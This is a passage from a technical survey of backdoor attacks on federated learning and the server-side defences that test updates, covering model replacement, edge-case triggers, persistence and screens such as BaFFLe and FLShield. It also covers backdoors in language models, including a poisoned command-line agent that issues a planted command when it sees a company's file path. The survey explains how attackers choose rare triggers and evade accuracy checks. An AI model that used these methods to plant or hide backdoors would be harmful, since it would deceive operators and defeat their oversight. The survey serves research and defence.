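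An attacker who controls several participants has more chances to be selected. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the participants did as well as data poisoning with 20%. In word prediction, 0.01% of the participants, or eight people, were enough for an average attack success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. For the number a data poisoner would need to match this, the paper gives 400 in its introduction but 2.5% of participants, or about 2,080, in its results section. Model replacement needs far fewer by either figure. The server randomly selects 100 of the 83,293 participants each round, so it would pick one of the eight attackers only about once in 104 rounds. The attack therefore depends on a single selection having a large effect.

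The researchers also planted ten word-prediction backdoors with one update. Immediately afterwards, each had an attack success rate of at least 90%, and main-task accuracy had fallen by less than 1%. A full percentage point would not be trivial on this task, because even good models predict only about one word in five. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered the observed drop negligible because accuracy already varied so much from round to round. That variation would also make it hard for an operator to set a threshold that catches such a drop without rejecting honest rounds.

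### How long the backdoors lasted

After the attack, honest participants continue to train the model on their own data, which gradually weakens the backdoor. It fades faster if their data resemble the trigger. The striped-wall backdoor worked better than the one for green cars, perhaps because green cars are more like the cars in other participants' photographs. In word prediction, backdoors faded sooner if the trigger was a common phrase or the planted word was relatively rare, though one of these weaker backdoors still remained effective for more than 20 rounds.

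A backdoor can last longer if its trigger is a rare phrase. About 94% of the word predictor's parameters are word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a participant's training changes only the embeddings of words in that participant's own posts. So if few people use the words in the trigger, training by honest participants rarely changes the parameters that hold the backdoor.

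The image backdoors were less stable. Their success rate dropped soon after the attack, then rose again without further action by the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the first honest updates moved the model out of a small region where the backdoor worked. But the attack had already shifted the model in the backdoor's direction, so later training tended to lead back to a version that had it.

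In a word-prediction run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the earliest rounds usually disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time. Early in training, everyone's data teach the model the same common patterns, such as frequent words, so honest participants' updates point in similar directions. Together they make a large change that overwrites the parameters encoding the backdoor. Later updates mostly reflect individual habits and largely cancel out when the server averages them. This cancellation also makes the model replacement more exact, which gives the attacker a second reason to attack late.

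Under plain averaging, a mature model with stable accuracy is the easiest to replace and the slowest to recover.

### Testing the accuracy of each submission

Comparing $G^t$ with $X$ tests the shared model after averaging. A server that can see individual submissions could instead test each participant's model before averaging and reject any with unusually low accuracy on the main task. This might catch the attacker, who submits a model in the same direction from $G^t$ as $X$ but much further away. That model may be inaccurate even if $X$ is accurate.

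Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this check, which they call accuracy auditing, by looking at how honest participants would fare under it. They began at round 10,000 of the image task, when the shared model was 91% accurate, and ran another 100 rounds. They considered this the most favourable case for the check, because local models generally become more similar to the shared model as training converges.

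Of the 100 participants, 28 submitted a model with only 10% accuracy at least once, which is what a model would score by guessing among ten classes. None of the 28 did this every time. The cause was ordinary variation in the data. Some participants had many photographs of a few classes and hardly any of the others, and a short period of fast training on such a set can ruin a model's performance on the other classes. When the researchers made the participants' data more uneven, more participants submitted models with low accuracy.

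A strict screen would therefore reject many honest participants, most likely those with unusual data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that excluding all such contributions would have left a shared model with poor accuracy, but they give no figure. The loss of accuracy would depend on the rule. With ten participants in each round, the 100 rounds produced 1,000 submissions, about ten per participant. Banning participants after one bad submission would remove more than a quarter of them. Rejecting only the bad submissions might reduce accuracy much less, but the paper reports only how many participants submitted at least one bad model, not the total number of bad models.

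Looser thresholds would exclude fewer honest participants but leave more room for an attacker, and the paper shows that an attacker can make malicious submissions look normal to such a check. A more basic problem is that even an honest local model's accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to the average. Testing the average avoids this problem, but after a successful attack the average is roughly $X$, which passes the test.

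### How realistic the single-round attack is

Later studies mostly treat model replacement as a laboratory result. They question how often an attacker could take part in training, how noticeable an oversized update is, and whether the model stays accurate on clean inputs.

Sun and colleagues note that a realistic system for phones might have ten million users or more, of whom the server picks 100 to 1,000 in each round. At 1,000 per round, it would pick any one phone about once in 10,000 rounds, so an attacker who wants regular access needs many phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) estimate that an attacker might pay about $25 for each device, and would then have to break into it, avoid detection by anti-malware services, and employ engineers to keep up with changes in the app. They conclude that an attacker could fully control at most about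 0.01% of the devices in a real system. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, that would still be 100,000 devices, or $2.5 million before any other costs. They add that people with such access could make money more directly, for instance through bank fraud.

Their experiments test attacks that lower overall accuracy, so the results do not apply to backdoors, but the cost estimates do. In the 2018 paper's image experiment, one attacker among 100 participants is 1% of the population, a hundred times the realistic limit of 0.01%. In its Reddit experiment, eight attackers among 83,293 users are just within that limit.

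Sun and colleagues reached a less alarming result with handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to read sevens written by 30 of them as ones. Without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the share of compromised participants and declined when that share fell below 1%. This backdoor was probably harder to maintain than one tied to a single odd sentence, because it covered about 300 varied images and honest participants could hold correctly labelled copies. The eight-attacker result therefore may not apply to every backdoor.

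Secure aggregation, which would hide an oversized update, is also less common than the 2018 paper assumed. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, surveyed nine industrial platforms and found that five did not offer it. A server on those five could in principle detect a scaled update, but seven of the nine platforms listed no built-in protection against poisoning, so an operator would have to add the check.

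Model replacement does not always preserve main-task accuracy. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), single-round attacks substantially reduced accuracy in the round of the attack on every image dataset tested. Three of the models largely recovered with further training, but the one trained on Tiny-ImageNet was still well below its starting accuracy 100 rounds later. A validation screen that compared the model's accuracy before and after the attack round could have rejected the update. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also found that scaling can noticeably damage accuracy, and they argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden should avoid scaling. Accuracy screening therefore offers some protection against model replacement, but not when the attack preserves accuracy, as in the 2018 experiments.

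Model replacement seems to require less access and control than Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) claim in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*. They call it highly effective but less realistic than repeated poisoning, because it typically requires privileged access and precise control over the aggregation. In the 2018 experiments, however, the attacker controlled only the compromised participants and had no influence over how the server combined updates. A stronger objection to the attack's realism is that an operator can easily block it. In *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks and defences, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a 99.4% success rate on CIFAR-10 for a single-round attack under plain averaging, and 0% when the server limited the size of updates. Their version also favoured the attacker more,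 since all the compromised participants, 10% of the total, took part in the same round.

Dao and colleagues consider it more practical to study attackers who submit poisoned updates whenever the server selects them. They tested this slower attack on CIFAR-10 with a fixed pattern as the trigger and 10% of participants compromised. Under plain averaging, its average success rate reached 58% after 300 rounds, and it stayed above 50% for another 263 rounds after the attackers stopped. Limiting the size of updates, which had stopped the single-round attack completely, lowered the success rate only from 58% to 49%.

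Chen, Zhao and colleagues likewise found that realistic conditions weaken backdoor attacks without eliminating them. They had the server choose participants at random, with between 1% and 10% of them compromised, and gave participants uneven data, devices and connections. Several attacks still had high success rates on images and text, but model replacement was largely ineffective on a table of shopping records and weak on one of hospital records. Their realistic setting excludes scaling, and they do not specify what scaling, if any, their version of model replacement used, so these results may understate the original attack's effect on such data.

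## Edge-case backdoors in federated learning

Model replacement depends on an oversized update, so a server can stop it by limiting the size of updates. Wang and colleagues studied a backdoor that depends instead on the choice of input. It targets edge cases, which are rare but natural inputs, such as a photograph of an aircraft in Southwest Airlines colours. An image classifier would normally recognise the aircraft, but after the attack it outputs "truck". As with the racing stripes in the 2018 attack, nobody has to alter the photograph.

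### What counts as an edge case

Let $P_X$ be the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives. Wang and colleagues call a set of labelled examples $D_{\text{edge}}$ a $p$-edge-case set if

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every } (x,y) \in D_{\text{edge}}$$

for some small $p > 0$. The definition puts no condition on the labels $y$, so they can be the wrong answers that an attacker wants.

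The definition excludes $p = 0$, the case of inputs that never occur naturally. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such inputs are easier to detect than rare but real ones. A filter can reject random noise without affecting legitimate users, but one strict enough to reject unfamiliar aircraft would probably also reject many legitimate photographs.

The definition limits the probability of each input separately, but the chance that a test includes a trigger depends on $q$, the share of all tasks that carry it. A thousand inputs with a probability of 1 in 10 million each add up to a $q$ of 1 in 10,000. The total matters more for photographs, because almost any individual photograph is extremely improbable. Southwest aircraft are an edge case because the whole category is rare. CIFAR-10, which this experiment also used, contains none, so no test drawn from it would include one,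 though a deployed classifier could still encounter one.

### Changing some outputs and leaving the rest alone

A small linear model shows how a backdoor can avoid any effect on clean inputs. Suppose a classifier describes each photograph by three numbers: $x_1$ for wings, $x_2$ for a cargo box and $x_3$ for Southwest's colours. It computes

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$$

and answers "aircraft" if $s$ is positive and "truck" if it is negative. With weights $(2, -2, 0)$, an ordinary aircraft $(1,0,0)$ scores 2, a truck $(0,1,0)$ scores −2, and a Southwest aircraft $(1,0,1)$ scores 2. Changing $w_3$ from 0 to −5 lowers the Southwest aircraft's score to −3, so the classifier now calls it a truck. Every clean photograph has $x_3 = 0$ and keeps exactly the score it had before. A validation screen would measure a difference of zero, however many clean photographs it used.

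In general, the attacker needs a direction in input space along which clean examples have no component, and this direction need not be a single coordinate. For example, if two of the numbers are always equal in clean photographs, raising the weight on one by 3 and lowering the weight on the other by 3 leaves every clean score unchanged but changes the score of any photograph in which the two numbers differ.

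Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues applies this idea to one layer of a fully connected ReLU network. Unlike their Propositions 1 and 2, which are about finding a backdoor, it is about whether one can exist. Let $x_j$ be the list of numbers that enters the layer when the network processes example $j$, let $W$ be the layer's weights, and let $\Delta$ be the change to them. The change has to satisfy

$$\Delta x_j = 0 \ \text{ for clean examples}, \qquad \Delta x_j = W e_j \ \text{ for edge-case examples}$$

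The first condition preserves the layer's output on clean examples. The second uses adversarial examples, where $e_j$ is the change the adversarial alteration makes to the layer's input. This condition makes the modified layer respond to the unaltered photograph as the original layer would to the altered one. The later layers are unchanged, so they produce the wrong answer that the altered photograph would have caused.

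With all the $x_j$ as rows of a matrix $X$, and the $e_j$ as columns of a matrix $E$ that has zeros for the clean examples, the two conditions become $\Delta X^{\top} = WE$. The smallest solution is

$$\Delta = W E\,(X X^{\top})^{-1} X$$

Multiplying it by $X^{\top}$ gives back $WE$. The theorem therefore has two main conditions. For every edge-case example, an alteration smaller than some $\varepsilon$ must produce the label the attacker wants. And $XX^{\top}$ must be invertible, which means that no row of $X$ is a combination of the others. If each layer's weight matrix also has norm at most 1, the size of the change satisfies

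$$\max_{i,\,j} \frac{\lVert W e_i \rVert}{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert} \;\le\; \lVert \Delta \rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

where $i$ runs over edge-case examples, $j$ over clean ones, and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of $X$, which is close to zero when the rows are nearly redundant. (The lower bound appears here in the form that the proof supports. The printed theorem has a different numerator.)

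The upper bound implies that if tiny changes to an input can fool the network, a small change to its weights may be enough to create a backdoor. The lower bound applies to backdoor inputs that resemble clean ones. If the layer receives almost the same numbers for both but has to respond differently, its weights must change a lot. In the linear model, an aircraft with only a small Southwest logo might be represented as $(1, 0, 0.1)$. To turn its score negative, $w_3$ would have to fall below −20, compared with −2 for a fully painted aircraft. A server can notice or limit large changes more easily, so Wang and colleagues take the lower bound as another reason for an attacker to prefer edge cases.

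The invertibility condition is demanding because the rows can be independent only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the last layer of the classifier that Wang and colleagues attacked has 512 inputs. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. The linear model has only three coordinates, yet its backdoor would not change the output for a million clean photographs, because all of them have $x_3 = 0$. Real data probably have small components in some directions, rather than none, in which case clean outputs would shift slightly.

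The theorem also does not show that an attacker can move the shared model to the required weights. Wang and colleagues infer from the theorem that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. That seems right for a defence that tries to make such weights impossible, but a server can also control who changes the weights and by how much.

### The five tasks

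Wang and colleagues planted edge-case backdoors in simulated federated learning on five tasks.

| Task | Participants | Selected per round | Edge-case inputs | Planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines aircraft | "Truck" |
| Reading handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from Ardis, a collection taken from old Swedish church records | "1" |
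| Classifying larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated class |
| Judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets naming the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
| Predicting the next word (Reddit) | 80,000 | 100 | Sentences about Athens | An unfavourable word |

The paper's appendix lists 10 selected participants per round for the Reddit task, instead of 100. The edge-case sets were small. The researchers tested the aircraft backdoor on 49 photographs, which they rotated to make 196, and the Lanthimos backdoor on 120 tweets. They tested the Athens backdoor on the same data that the attacker had trained on, so its success rate shows that the model learned those few sentences but is weak evidence of how it treats other sentences about Athens.

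The attackers needed only to poison their data with wrongly labelled edge cases, not to submit specially constructed updates. In the 2018 experiments, data poisoning had made very slow progress. Wang and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors can succeed if 0.5% to 1% of participants are malicious.

They varied this share directly only on CIFAR-10, where 0.5% is one of the 200 participants. In most of the other experiments, a single attacker took part in every tenth round. Attacking less often slowed the backdoor, but it still took hold if training went on long enough. Even 0.5% is fifty times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for a large deployed system, so the result applies more readily to a consortium of a few hundred participants than to an app with millions of users.

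Wang and colleagues also tested the conjecture that backdoors use a network's spare capacity. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width of a network's layers made it easier to backdoor, and halving the width made it harder. The same held for the sentiment models. This fits the linear picture, since a wider layer has more directions that the clean data may leave unused. However, using a smaller model as a defence also lowers accuracy on the main task.

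### When honest participants hold the same examples

In the main experiments, only the attacker had any edge-case examples. Wang and colleagues then gave some of them to honest participants, with correct labels. They compared three arrangements:

- The attacker held all the edge-case examples.
- The attacker held half, and about 2% of honest participants held the rest.
- The attacker held a tenth, and about 5% of honest participants held the rest.

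On all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest participants held more of the edge-case examples, but it was still relatively strong when they held half. Wang and colleagues believe that honest participants' training on the correctly labelled examples erases the backdoor.

The linear model shows how this could happen. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the input number that it multiplies. Clean photographs have $x_3 = 0$, which is why a test on them misses the backdoor and also why training on them leaves $w_3$ at its planted value of −5. The rare photographs of Southwest aircraft have $x_3 = 1$, so each training step on one correctly labelled "aircraft" pushes $w_3$ back up and weakens the backdoor.

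How often the server selects these participants also matters. On CIFAR-10, the server picks 10 of 200 participants in each round. If 2% ofTheM, or about four people, have the right photographs, the server would pick one of them about twice over ten rounds, while the attacker takes part once. With 5%, or about ten people, it would pick one of them about five times over the same period. A few people with the right photographs can therefore send more of the updates that affect this backdoor than the attacker does.

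One weakness of the experiment is that the attacker kept fewer examples as honest participants received more. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's supply would have shrunk from 784 training images to about 78. Some of the backdoor's weakening may come from this loss rather than from honest training.

The appendix to an earlier version of the paper describes a different setup for the Athens sentences. The researchers spread 40,000 or 72,000 copies of a sentence with the same opening and a favourable ending among the 80,000 participants, and put 100 copies of the unfavourable sentence in the attacker's data. With ten participants per round and one attack every ten rounds, the honest participants selected between attacks would hold about 50 or 90 favourable copies in total. Training therefore used roughly similar numbers of favourable and unfavourable copies, despite the large pool of participants.

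*Chameleon* (Dai and Li, 2023) separated the two effects by keeping the attack fixed and changing only the honest participants' data. The attacker replaced a CIFAR-10 model at round 3,000 with one that labelled cars in front of a striped wall as birds. The backdoor lasted much longer when the honest participants who trained afterwards had no other cars in their data. It faded sooner when they had no birds, apparently because training on real birds reinforces the features the model associates with the planted label. Removing any other class made very little difference.

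This is better evidence that honest examples erase a backdoor, although it comes from one backdoor on one dataset. It also suggests that the examples do not have to match the trigger exactly, because the cars that weakened the backdoor had no striped wall behind them. But a rough match may not be enough. CIFAR-10 includes many ordinary aircraft, and honest participants trained on them throughout the Southwest experiment without preventing the backdoor. The attacker returned repeatedly in that experiment, however.

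### Choosing test cases

The same rare examples can help a validation screen. If the operator deliberately includes correctly labelled Southwest aircraft in the trusted validation set, the backdoor produces visible errors. Those examples need a separate score, however, because edge-case backdoors tend to go unnoticed when quality is measured by aggregate performance, as Wang and colleagues note. Suppose a validation set of 20,000 tasks includes 20 Southwest aircraft, and a backdoor reduces the number the model gets right from 18 to 6. Accuracy on those aircraft falls from 90% to 30%, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.06 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

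Scoring each kind of input separately is practical even when there are many kinds. An operator could test the model on 1,000 groups of 20 examples and flag any group in which it gets ten or fewer right. A clean model that is right 90% of the time would be flagged on a given group about 7 times in a million, so the chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 groups is below 1%. If a backdoor cuts accuracy on one group to 30%, the rule will flag that group 98% of the time. Rare inputs are often hard even for clean models, though. A model that is right only 60% of the time would be flagged on about a quarter of such groups, so the operator would do better to compare each group's score with that of the previous model.

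The defender has to guess which rare inputs an attacker might target. An airline's colours, the handwriting of Swedish priests, Cretan dress, a Greek film director and the city of Athens have little in common, so thinking of one would not lead a defender to the others. Even if the defender tests a thousand groups of inputs, an attacker can choose something outside them, so good scores on the tested groups are weak evidence about the rest.

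A sensible starting point is rare inputs where a mistake would do serious harm, such as an unusual emergency vehicle for a driving system. Wang and colleagues also note that edge-case failures disproportionately affect small groups of users, such as people whose handwriting is uncommon in the United States. These users are the most likely to have correctly labelled examples, so their participation improves training and testing unless the server rejects their updates for being unusual.

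### Rare and natural triggers in newer tests

Later experiments confirm that edge-case backdoors can work, but the results depend heavily on the dataset. Dao and colleagues compared them with the fixed-pattern attack described earlier, again under plain averaging. They compromised 10% of participants, at least ten times the share that Wang and colleagues considered sufficient. They measured the average success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, then counted for how many of the next 300 rounds the success rate stayed above 50%.

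| Dataset | Trigger | Success rate | Rounds above 50% after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Edge case | 46.6% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Edge case | 91.6% | 198 |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Fixed pattern | 65.2% | 48 |

Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than fixed patterns. The handwriting results support this, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest the opposite. The zero for CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret, because the success rate never rose above 50.5% during the attack and may have stayed just under the threshold for a long time afterwards. Limiting the size of updates barely changed the edge-case success rate on either dataset.

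A backdoor can fail when only a small share of participants have poisoned data. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) had ten participants jointly train 7-billion-parameter language models to answer questions, with the natural word "Firstly" as the trigger. The attack success rate stayed below 1% when one participant had poisoned data and rose above 60% when four did, while accuracy on clean questions remained fairly stable. The affected participants were honest and only a tenth of their data was poisoned, so the backdoor had much less support than a deliberate attacker would give it.

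In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) studied backdoors in federated image classification triggered by plausible natural features such as sunglasses, and found that these backdoors remained a practical threat. They warn that testing a defence only against artificial patches can make it look more robust than it is.

A trigger can also be rare in tests but common for a particular user. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this outside federated learning in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train a language model with 4 billion parameters, then trained the model on clean data to act as a command-line agent. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in that company's everyday work but in few standard tests. The agent issued the planted command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7%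 of prompts containing such a path. An artificial string of rare characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts, but those prompts were of a different kind, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Hu and colleagues conclude that testing capability on clean inputs does not reveal the backdoor. An operator would be more likely to encounter this trigger in a validation set drawn from the organisation's own work than in a public benchmark. The operator would also have to check the commands the agent issues.

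Whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor from a language model seems to depend on the trigger. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), such training almost completely removed backdoors with simple artificial triggers from two small models, leaving success rates of 0% and under 5%, but did not remove those with triggers optimised to last. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a question gradually faded as participants trained on their own clean data, and contrasts it with backdoors tied to rare words, which ordinary training seldom affects.

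A defender who knows the trigger can create correctly labelled examples that contain it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes training a language model on texts in which a known trigger is followed by the ordinary continuation, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger. The outcome is much less certain when the trigger is unknown. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the defender tried to displace an unknown backdoor by training in a harmless one with a different trigger. This erased the original in 56 of 100 cases, left it intact in 15, and left it partly intact or changed in the other 29.

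## Federated defences that test updates on trusted data

A server in federated learning can try to catch a bad update before it enters the shared model by testing it on examples with known answers. The simplest tests check only whether accuracy falls. More detailed tests measure which classes the errors fall in, how confident the model is in its correct answers, or how its inner layers respond. Some of these have caught backdoors that a check of overall accuracy would miss, but they require more from the participants, who usually have to supply the data.

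### Rejection by error rate or loss

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* adapts the 2008 spam-filter test, Reject On Negative Impact. In one version, the server discards the submissions that most raise the shared model's error rate on a small validation set. A second version uses the loss instead. The loss on one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A model that assigns the right digit a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one that assigns it 60% has a loss of 0.51, although both may answer correctly. The loss can therefore reveal a change too small to alter any answer.

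The experiments used 100 simulated devices, 20 of them malicious, which together trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The attackers aimed to raise the error rate on all inputs. The validation set contained 100 images. The server combined the remaining submissions using one of three rules that resist outliers. Krum keeps only the submission closest to its neighbours, while the trimmed mean and the median ignore extreme values of each parameter. The experiments tested Krum against an attack designed to defeat it, and the other two rules against an attack designed to defeat the trimmed mean. The table gives the final error rates.

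| Rule for combining submissions | No attack | Attack, no screen | Attack, error-rate rejection | Attack, loss rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Rejection by loss undid the damage under two of the rules but left most of it under Krum. Rejection by error rate helped little, and under the median it increased the damage, because such a screen can remove honest submissions. The small validation set is probably part of the reason error rate worked poorly. Leaving out one submission in 100 barely changes the shared model and may not change any of its answers on 100 images, so many submissions would tie on error rate while still differing in loss.

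Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *FedGraM*, likewise found that accuracy on 100 examples was a poor guide to the quality of local models, especially early in training. They re-tested a version of Reject On Negative Impact on CIFAR-10 with 500 participants. Under one attack, the shared model reached 71% accuracy when 5% of participants were malicious, but only 49% when 15% were. Their own method uses just one image per class to measure how differently a model's inner layers represent the classes, and discards the 30% of models that separate them worst. With this method, accuracy was about 73% at both percentages of malicious participants.

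Both papers study attacks that do general damage, so neither result shows that these screens stop backdoors. A backdoored submission can leave the error rate unchanged or lower it, in which case the server would discard honest submissions instead. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks* also mentions a variant of the spam-filter test for targeted attacks. This variant measures the effect only on the classification that the attacker wants to change, so the defender must already know the target.

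### Comparing an update with its peers

A server can also test each update by itself. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, measure accuracy after the update minus accuracy before it. With shared model $\theta$, participant $i$'s update $\Delta_i$ and validation set $V$,

$$g_i = \text{acc}_V(\theta + \Delta_i) - \text{acc}_V(\theta)$$

Here $V$ consists of 1,000 images of handwritten digits that the server holds, so one changed answer moves $g_i$ by 0.1 percentage points.

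Rejecting every update with a negative $g_i$ would discard some useful updates from honest participants. Suppose an honest participant's images are nearly all 3s and 8s. After local training, the participant's model answers "3" or "8" too readily and does worse on the other eight digits, so the rule would reject the update. Averaging the update with those of other participants would largely cancel that bias, while the shared model would keep some of what the update added about 3s and 8s. The same problem arose in the 2018 accuracy-auditing experiment.

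Shrestha and Joshi therefore compare each update with the others in its round. They take the median of the $g_i$, measure how far each value lies from it, and divide by a typical distance:

$$z_i = \frac{g_i - \text{median}(g)}{1.4826 \times \text{median}\,|g - \text{median}(g)|}$$

The server rejects updates with $z_i$ below −3.5. Suppose ten updates change accuracy by +1, −1, −2, −3, −3, −4, −4, −5, −6 and −40 points. A "no decrease" rule would admit only the first. The median change is −3.5 points and the median distance from it is 1.5 points, so the peer-relative rule rejects updates that lose more than about 11 points, which here is only the last one.

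The full method adds a check on the direction and size of each update. In the tests, 10 of the 50 participants relabelled every digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. With moderately uneven data, the screen rejected 96% of malicious updates and kept 90% of honest ones. With very uneven data, it rejected 89% and kept 77%, and the final model was 95.3% accurate. A simpler method that gave distrusted participants less weight but rejected nobody reached 96.4%, so in this case rejecting updates lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Even with no attackers, the screen rejected a tenth of honest updates.

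Flipping every label lowers the model's accuracy on all ten digits, which a test on 1,000 ordinary images can easily detect. Shrestha and Joshi explicitly exclude backdoors from their study. An update that plants a backdoor but otherwise affects accuracy as honest updates do would score close to the median, so a threshold tight enough to reject it would also reject many honest updates.

### BaFFLe: errors by class, and a vote

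The screens described so far need data on the server, which Dao and colleagues warn may violate federated learning's guarantee of privacy. In BaFFLe, by Andreina and colleagues, participants test the model on their own devices. The server averages the updates as usual, then sends the new shared model to ten randomly chosen participants to judge. These participants never see individual updates, so the method works with secure aggregation.

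Each validator calculates two error rates for every class. For cars, these are the share of the validator's images that show cars but get another label, and the share that the model wrongly labels as cars. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers. The validator records how much each number has changed since the last accepted model, then uses the local outlier factor to compare these changes with those between earlier accepted models. This factor measures how isolated a point is relative to its nearest neighbours. If the new model's factor is higher than the average for recent models, the validator votes to reject it. If enough validators vote to reject, the server discards the whole round and returns to the previous model.

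Counting errors by class can reveal a change that leaves overall accuracy the same. Suppose a model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 photographs in each of ten classes. After an update, it mislabels another 30 cars as birds but labels 30 more photographs correctly across the other classes. Accuracy is still 90%, but errors on cars have risen from 100 to 130. If honest rounds usually change that number by about five, an increase of 30 stands out.

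Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe against model replacement by a single attacker. On CIFAR-10, they used the striped-wall backdoor from 2018, and none of the validators had photographs that would trigger it. Using a history of about 20 models and requiring five votes to reject, BaFFLe caught every attack and wrongly rejected between 2% and 4% of honest rounds. When the server ran the same test alone on its own data, it also caught every attack but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds. On the FEMNIST handwriting data, the participants made no errors of either kind.

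The CIFAR-10 result is the best evidence that a backdoor can leave traces in a model's results on clean test data even if average accuracy stays high. Andreina and colleagues attribute it to the variety of participants' data. An attacker can make the model behave normally on their own images but cannot check it on everyone else's. The type of attack may also have made the backdoor easier to detect. Model replacement makes the shared model close to one participant's model, and one participant's data are usually uneven, so errors could shift between classes even without a backdoor. A backdoor introduced gradually, through updates of normal size, might cause a much smaller shift.

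The FEMNIST result is less relevant because that attack used no rare trigger. It made the model mislabel an entire class, which an ordinary accuracy test would probably have detected. Each setting was also tested against only 15 attacks, three in each of five runs, so a perfect score is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 18%. The length of the history also strongly affected the results. With ten earlier models instead of 20, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, the participants missed 60% of attacks in one of the CIFAR-10 settings. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results.

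The evaluation also included attackers who knew about the check and tried to keep the errors in every class normal. Participants and the server voting together still caught all of these attacks. Participants alone missed 11% of them in one of three settings, and the server alone missed a third in two of the settings.

The vote requires most validators to be honest and competent. Andreina and colleagues found that in the worst case half of the honest validators misjudged a model, and calculated that the vote would then work with at most three malicious validators out of ten. If a fifth of all participants were malicious, a random group of ten would include four or more malicious validators about 12% of the time. BaFFLe also needs a history of mostly clean models, so it cannot start until training has stabilised. Sending this history takes about 200 MB per selected participant, which compression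 could reduce to about 20 MB.

### Later tests of BaFFLe

BaFFLe did much worse in *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who trained the poisoned model to resemble honest ones. The backdoor reached an 80% success rate. The original result therefore does not hold in every setting, but the conditions in this test were less favourable to BaFFLe. The test started from round 100, when the model was far less settled than in the original experiments, which began after 10,000 rounds. *CrowdGuard*'s usual setup also makes 45% of participants malicious, and if this test did the same, that share was well above what BaFFLe can tolerate.

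Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, object that BaFFLe can only accept or reject a whole round, so an attacker who takes part often enough can stop the training altogether. With ten participants per round, about 10% of rounds include an attacker if 1% of participants are malicious on average. If 10% are malicious, 65% of rounds include an attacker, and even a perfect detector would discard all of those rounds, including the honest participants' updates.

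Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, make a similar point about wasted rounds and add that a careful attacker's model can do as well on validation data as an honest participant's. Their method rejects individual participants instead. The server runs each local model on a small set of clean images and measures how different the model's outputs are for every pair of images. Two models can classify all the same images correctly and still differ in how similar their outputs are for a cat and a dog. The server removes models whose pattern of differences is unlike the rest, then repeats the comparison among those that remain, because removing the most obvious attackers exposes others. Across 30 attack settings with images and text, the method's average F1 score, which combines the share of attackers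 caught with the share of removed participants who were attackers, was 97.6%. The server must see each participant's model, so the method does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

### Loss by class for groups of updates

FLShield also removes individual updates, but it tests them on participants' data. A participant who received another person's model might reconstruct some of the training images from it, so Kabir and colleagues send out blends of several updates instead. In one version, the server clusters similar updates and averages each cluster. In the other, it makes one blend per participant, giving that person's update a quarter of the weight and similar updates the rest. When the researchers tried to reconstruct images from the blends, the results were unrecognisable.

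For each class $k$, a validator compares the previous shared model $G$ with the blend $E$:

$$\text{score}_k = \text{mean loss of } G \text{ on class } k - \text{mean loss of } E \text{ on class } k$$

A low score means the blend improved accuracy on that class only slightly or reduced it. The server discards reports that differ greatly from the others, averages the rest, and ranks each blend by its lowest class score. It keeps the updates behind the top half of the blends. The lowest score matters because a targeted attack may harm only one class. When Kabir and colleagues ranked blends by their average score in a label-flipping test, the final model's accuracy on the attacked class fell from 84% to 73%.

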